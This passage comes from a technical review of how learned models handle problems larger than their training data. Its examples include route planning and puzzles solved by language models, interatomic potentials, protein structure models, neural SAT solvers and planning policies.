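If compounding were the only problem, the model would find the whole route about as often as it found both halves. Peng and colleagues propose measuring the shortfall as the logarithm of expected over observed success, which is 0.09 for the shorter group and 0.41 for the longer one. The model therefore did worse on longer routes than compounding alone would explain, and it failed on many whose halves it could find separately.

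Adding a few longer routes of 32 and 34 steps to the training data, about 1% of the total, raised success at 30 steps to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. The 32- and 34-step routes put 30 steps within the training range, so they removed the size shift instead of teaching the model to overcome it.

In reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for each correct shortest route. This prevented the decline that came with prolonged supervised training, but never produced better results than the best supervised model. Because the reinforcement learning used the same short routes as the supervised training, the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from rewards on longer routes, which is how ResizeCO improved on large routing problems.

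Extra computation at test time raised success, but success still declined as problems got larger. Tong and colleagues sampled ten routes and chose either the most common or the shortest. Choosing the shortest worked better, but even then the reinforcement-learning model only matched the supervised model's single attempt.

Writing more before answering may help models solve larger problems in cases where extra samples do not. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) found that models that wrote out a map of a grid before planning a route still performed well on problems twice as large as those in training. The performance of the other methods declined rapidly beyond the training range.

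### Puzzles of growing size

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether failures on large puzzles show a limit in language models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested such models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size.

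A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed much of the collapse to the design of the test. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, so a full list of moves can exceed a model's output limit. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, the models did well.

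A model that can write a correct program for the puzzle knows the procedure, but it may still make a mistake when it lists every move. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would complete only 36% of 10-disk puzzles. But neither compounding errors nor a limit on output length explains all the failures. One model almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31 moves but failed on a solvable river crossing that needs 11. The Apple researchers suggested that it had seen few examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training.

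Models from early 2026, since replaced by newer ones, still did worse on longer solutions in a different planning test. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), since updated with these models, a model must list the actions that take an agent through a grid. When tasks on medium-sized grids were split into thirds by route length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97% of the shortest third and 38% of the longest. Success fell to 50% at solutions of about 30 actions for Kimi K2.5, 23 to 25 for the Claude models and 9 for GPT-5.4.

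Grid size mattered less than solution length. With 120 obstacles, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 48.3% of tasks in a large grid and 80.0% in a larger one, where the obstacles were further apart and the routes were not much longer.

None of these results directly measures length generalisation, because the sizes of the puzzles and plans in the models' training data are unknown. A model that solves a 10-disk puzzle may have been trained on full solutions of that size, and one that fails on 30-action plans may have been trained on longer ones.

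## Molecules, proteins, logical satisfiability and planning

In chemistry, biology, logic and planning, the size of an instance is its number of atoms, residues, variables or objects, respectively, and researchers usually know the sizes a model was trained on. How well the model handles larger instances depends largely on whether the correct answer can be broken into parts like those in its training data. The energy of a large molecule usually can be, the shape of a long protein only partly, and a solution to a logical formula mostly cannot. For plans, it depends on the domain.

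### Energies as sums over atoms

A learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, so that a computer can simulate how they move. Researchers train these models on small systems because the labels come from quantum chemistry calculations, which take much longer for large systems. The time for density functional theory, the usual method, grows with about the third power of the number of atoms, so a system ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long to label. For coupled cluster, the standard high-accuracy method, the time grows with about the seventh power, and the same increase in size multiplies it by about ten million.

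Most potentials write the energy as a sum,

E = ε(surroundings of atom 1) + … + ε(surroundings of atom N),

where the same network ε computes every term from the atoms within a cutoff radius. The cutoff is typically 5 to 10 Å (0.5 to 1 nanometres), according to *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025). Suppose the true energy also has this form, and each learned term is within e of the correct one for all surroundings like those in the training data. If a larger system contains only such surroundings, its total error is at most N × e and its error per atom is at most e, however large N is.

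Hooven, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems*, examined when this condition holds. They used alkanes, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. They trained a separate potential on each of the eight shortest alkanes in liquid form, from methane (one carbon) to octane (eight), and tested it on the others. Force errors fell from 20–30 meV/Å to 3–6 meV/Å once the training molecule was butane (four carbons; 1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Butane is the shortest alkane whose carbon chain can twist, so potentials trained on shorter ones see no examples of that movement. Training on molecules longer than hexane (six carbons) brought little further improvement, because the surroundings of hexane's inner carbons already resemble those in longer chains.

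### Error per atom and total error

The energies transferred less well than the forces. Each potential's energy error was well above 1 meV per atom on alkanes it had not trained on. For potentials trained on butane or longer alkanes, most of the error was a constant offset that depended on the share of carbon atoms. An offset does not affect the forces, which depend only on how the energy changes as atoms move, but it affects energy comparisons between molecules.

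A small error per atom can add up to a large total. A sample of 64 octane molecules has 1,664 atoms, so an error of 1 meV per atom comes to 1.7 eV if all the errors have the same sign. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel and the total is about 0.04 eV. Real errors combine both kinds. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a study of liquid water by Kellner and Ceriotti, in which the systematic part of the error grew roughly in proportion to the system size N and the rest grew with √N.

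The largest error on any single atom can also grow with system size. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) took potentials trained on ice systems of up to 288 atoms and tested them on systems of up to 1,728. In larger systems, the atom with the most uncertain prediction had a larger force error, and its surroundings were less like those in the training data. A larger system is more likely to contain a rare arrangement of atoms, even if the typical atom's surroundings stay the same.

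Walsh, Bertin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials*, trained a potential for metal alloys on small structures and used it to simulate radiation damage in systems of a billion atoms. Systems of that size are too large to check with quantum calculations, so confidence in the result rests on the argument about local surroundings and on tests with smaller structures.

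Molecules enter excited states when they absorb light, and the energy this takes is not a simple sum over the parts of a system. Two identical molecules far apart have twice the energy of one, but exciting one of them takes the same energy as if the other were absent. *Toward universal excited-state machine-learned potentials* (2026) therefore computes excited states from a matrix of local excitations. The average error in their energies was 0.177 eV on randomly chosen test molecules and 0.182 eV on larger ones. The model's ground-state forces had a slope of 0.99 against the correct values at every molecule size. For an existing model, X-MACE, the slope fell from 0.97 for molecules with 10 to 14 heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms to 0.66 for those with 20. X-MACE's forces in the largest molecules were therefore about a third too weak, although they still correlated closely with the correct ones.

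### Interactions beyond the cutoff

Electric forces act over much longer distances than the cutoff. In a vacuum, two opposite unit charges attract with an energy of 0.72 eV at 20 Å and 0.36 eV at 40 Å, but a potential with a 10 Å cutoff gives the same energy at both distances. Local potentials often work anyway because nearby positive and negative charges cancel, so distant regions have almost no net effect. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) lists cases where this cancellation isn't enough, including pairs of charged molecules as they separate and charged defects in solids. A local potential can also be accurate for a liquid and fail for the vapour of the same substance.

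Doubling the cutoff gives each atom about eight times as many neighbours, which makes the calculation much slower. Message passing extends the reach with less computation, since each round carries information one cutoff further. But *Long-range electrostatics in atomistic machine learning* (2026) points out that message passing cannot carry information across a gap that contains no atoms.

Another approach is to calculate the electric energy from the atoms' charges with the known physical formula, which works at any distance. But the charges can depend on the whole system, because electrons may move from one end of a molecule to the other. *The Evolution of Machine Learning Potentials for Molecules, Reactions and Materials* (2025) notes that a network misses this if it predicts each charge from local surroundings. In charge equilibration, the network instead uses local surroundings to predict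 how strongly each atom attracts electrons, and a separate calculation then finds the charges for the whole system.

Neither remedy covers every case. In cumulenes, which are chains of carbon atoms joined by double bonds, the electrons spread along the chain, so the energy depends on how the two ends are twisted relative to each other. A term for the electric interaction between charges does not account for this dependence.

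A fast quantum method can supply some of the missing long-range effects. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) uses one as a baseline and trains a local potential on the difference between the baseline's energies and coupled-cluster energies. The fast method must run on every large system, but coupled cluster is needed only for the small training molecules.

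### Proteins longer than the training crops

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many structure models store information about every pair of residues, so doubling the length of the chain at least quadruples the memory needed for these pairs. Researchers therefore often train on shorter pieces of the chain, called crops. *HD-Prot* (2025) trains a protein language model and crops chains of more than 512 residues to a random length between 384 and 512. A crop of consecutive residues shows how nearby parts of the chain fold, but it contains no contacts between residues that are further apart along the chain than the length of the crop.

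One way to handle longer chains is to predict them in pieces. The model in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) was trained on inputs of at most 200 residues. For a chain of 706, it predicts 507 overlapping crops separately, and a fixed rule merges the predictions. The network never receives an input longer than those in training, so extrapolation depends entirely on the merging rule. About 52% of the residue pairs in that chain never occur in the same crop. Their relative positions depend on a series of overlaps, along which small errors can build up.

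Predicting the whole structure at once avoids the merging step. *Fold-CP* (2026) split the work of the predictor Boltz-2 across four graphics processors so that it could predict a complex of 3,605 residues in a single pass. The prediction scored 0.83 for overall shape (TM-score), 0.72 for local distances (lDDT) and 0.56 for how well the chains fit together (DockQ), where 1 is perfect on each scale. It was compared with an experimental structure of a related complex, in which one protein shares only about half its sequence with its counterpart in the prediction, so some of the mismatch may reflect real differences between the complexes rather than prediction errors. One complex is also not enough to show how accuracy changes with length.

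*Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) examines how length affects language models that write a protein structure as a series of tokens. Accuracy barely fell with length below 500 residues but dropped sharply beyond that. Much of the drop came from contacts between residues that are far apart along the chain, which make up a larger share of the contacts in long proteins. After a correction for these contacts, accuracy relative to a specialist folding model still tended to fall with length, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. One reason may be that longer proteins require more generation steps.

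Some models generate new protein backbones. The usual test is whether a backbone is designable, meaning that a structure predictor folds some designed sequence back into the same shape. *Proteina* (2025) reports that most of its backbones were designable at 800 residues, where the performance of the earlier models it was compared with collapsed. But 800 residues is only 4% longer than the longest proteins in its training data, which had 768. *Rigidity-Aware Geometric Pretraining for Protein Design and Conformational Ensembles* (2026) tested a larger extrapolation, from at most 384 residues in training to 700 and 800. Only one of the pretraining methods it compared produced designable structures at those lengths, judging by the best of 50 samples.

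### NeuroSAT and its paired formulas

A logical formula consists of clauses such as "x or not y", whose literals are variables or their negations. Each clause can be checked separately, but the formula is hard to solve in parts. Setting one variable can force the value of another, which forces a third, so the right choice may depend on clauses anywhere in the formula. In 2-SAT these forced choices form simple chains, which Mohsenvand's cold attention layer learned to follow, but longer clauses are much harder.

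Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a graph network called NeuroSAT to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. They made the training formulas in pairs. For each pair, a program added random clauses one at a time, checking the formula with a conventional solver after each addition, until the formula became unsatisfiable. The program then negated one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner.

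For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" have only one solution, in which x and y are both true. Adding "not x or not y" rules it out. Negating the first literal of that clause, to give "x or not y", allows it again. This always works, whichever literal is negated, because every solution to the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false. The two formulas differ in a single literal, so the network cannot tell them apart by simple statistics such as the number of clauses.

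Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds of message passing. It classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly. The training labels only marked each formula as satisfiable or not, but the researchers could read a solution from the network's internal states for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. On formulas with 200 variables, it solved fewer than 10% of the satisfiable ones in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many rounds. The extra rounds helped because the network had learned a kind of search. On unsatisfiable formulas, it kept searching and almost never answered "satisfiable".

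### Later satisfiability networks

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, trained successors to NeuroSAT on solutions. A formula can have many solutions, and a fixed label penalises the network for finding a different one, so they used the solution closest to the network's current prediction as the label. The table gives the share of satisfiable formulas solved within 100 rounds of message passing.

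| Variables | Trained on up to 40 | Expected from compounding | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | – | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 55% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 31% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 9% | 36.5% |

The estimates in the third column are calculated as if a large formula were several independent formulas of 40 variables, so the estimate for 400 variables is 0.79¹⁰. The network did worse than the estimate at every larger size, as expected if the parts also have to agree with one another. Training on up to 100 variables helped a great deal, although it is hard to explain why that network did better at 200 variables than at 100.

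Neither training on solutions nor training without labels was consistently better in this study. At 40 variables, one network design solved 68.8% of satisfiable formulas when trained on solutions and 51.6% when trained without labels, while another solved 56.8% when trained on solutions and 62.0% without labels. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference, with its version of NeuroSAT doing much better on 3-SAT when trained without labels.

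They also compared unsupervised networks with conventional solvers. The networks trained on formulas with 16 to 256 variables and, at test time, ran for twice as many rounds as the formula had variables. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) introduced QuerySAT, which proposes an assignment in every round, measures how well it satisfies the clauses and uses the result in the next round. Focused Metropolis search needs no training. It repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and considers switching the value of one of its variables. The table gives the share of formulas each solver solved, counting only formulas that at least one solver could solve.

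| Solver | 3-SAT: up to 256 variables | 3-SAT: 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT: up to 256 variables | 4-SAT: 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 71.1% | 47.5% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.6% |

The formulas had the same range of clauses per variable at every size, so each variable's surroundings were much the same in large formulas as in small ones. New local patterns therefore can't explain NeuroSAT's decline. Focused Metropolis search did slightly better on large 4-SAT formulas than on small ones, so the larger formulas were not harder for every method. QuerySAT's smaller decline suggests that checking each proposed assignment helps, but QuerySAT took 134 seconds on average for a 3-SAT formula with 1,024 variables, compared with 1.8 seconds for focused Metropolis search.

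A network can also guide a conventional solver, where its mistakes slow the search but do not make the answer wrong. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) trained a network on formulas with 20 to 40 variables to suggest which variables the solver should try first. The network noticeably sped up the solver CaDiCaL on formulas up to five to ten times larger, but the benefit shrank rapidly beyond that.

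### Plans with more objects

In planning, a domain fixes the rules, and an instance supplies the objects, the starting state and the goal. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A learned policy chooses the next action, and can do so using a value function, which estimates how many steps remain after each possible action.

In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks on optimal plans for small instances. They discarded any instance that an optimal planner could not solve within 20 minutes, so the time needed to compute labels again limited the training sizes. One kind of network estimated the value of each state, and another estimated the value of each action directly, which is faster. The table gives the largest number of objects each network reached before its success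 rate fell below 30%. Testing stopped at 100 objects.

| Domain | Objects in training | State values | Action values | Action values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 55 |
| Satellite | 5–31 | 50 | 37 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |

The plain action-value networks did badly because they were trained on optimal plans, which contain only good actions. A network could fit these plans by giving every action in a state nearly the same value, which made its choices almost random. The penalty forces actions outside the plan to have worse values. In Blocksworld, the plain network failed even at sizes within its training range, so size generalisation was not the problem.

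On seven domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, the best version solved an average of 59.7% of instances, compared with 27.0% for state values and 54.9% for LAMA-first, a conventional planner. Each method had one minute per instance.

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead, training on up to 20 blocks and testing on up to 488. The table gives the number of competition instances that its policy and LAMA, a fuller version of the same planner, each solved with an hour per instance.

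| Domain | Policy: all 90 | LAMA: all 90 | Policy: hardest 30 | LAMA: hardest 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 57 | 30 | 3 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Satellite | 88 | 90 | 28 | 30 |
| Transport | 86 | 72 | 27 | 12 |
| Ferry | 80 | 74 | 20 | 14 |
| Rovers | 67 | 78 | 13 | 18 |
| Childsnack | 64 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 13 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
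| Total | 668 | 586 | 182 | 108 |

The figures favour the policy a little, because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five saved versions and reported the best result.

The policy chooses among states reached by a short search instead of among single actions. The search keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time, such as "the truck holds package 3". Delivering n packages then takes 2n choices, one to pick up each package and one to drop it off, however large the map is, because the search handles the travel. The network repeats the same kind of choice for each package.

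Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, does not break up this way, because one push can block another box's route or make the puzzle unsolvable. Floortile also has many dead ends, but the training signal seems to matter more there. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that failed attempts rarely gave their policy useful examples. Müller's networks, which learned from optimal plans, solved 37.8% of the Floortile instances.

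Each of these policies works in only one domain. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the network a description of the domain's rules as part of its input. A single policy trained on seven domains solved 58.3% of their test instances, compared with 59.3% for separate policies for each domain. On large instances from a domain left out of training, it solved 22.6% on average, compared with 3.3% for random choices.

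### States that a graph network cannot tell apart

More training cannot help if the network gives two different states the same value. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) searched 18 sets of planning problems for states that message passing cannot distinguish and found none in 11. In Blocksworld, it found a finished state and an unfinished one that message passing could not distinguish, where the graph of one was two rings of six nodes and the graph of the other was one ring of twelve. In Ferry, the network could not distinguish two cars at their correct destinations from the same cars with their places swapped. Marking which goals were already met solved the problem in Ferry, but Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite still had pairs of states that the network could not distinguish.

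*Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (2025) argues that relational GNNs, a popular kind of planning network, cannot learn some features that ordinary message passing can, although earlier work had said they could.

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the number of layers in a planning network also limits the length of the shortest paths it can compute.

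Search can get around both limits. Aichmüller's policy solved 88 of the 90 Satellite instances and every test instance in Grid and Logistics, even though all three domains contain states that message passing cannot distinguish. The search passes through the intermediate states, so the network only needs to compare the states where the search ends.
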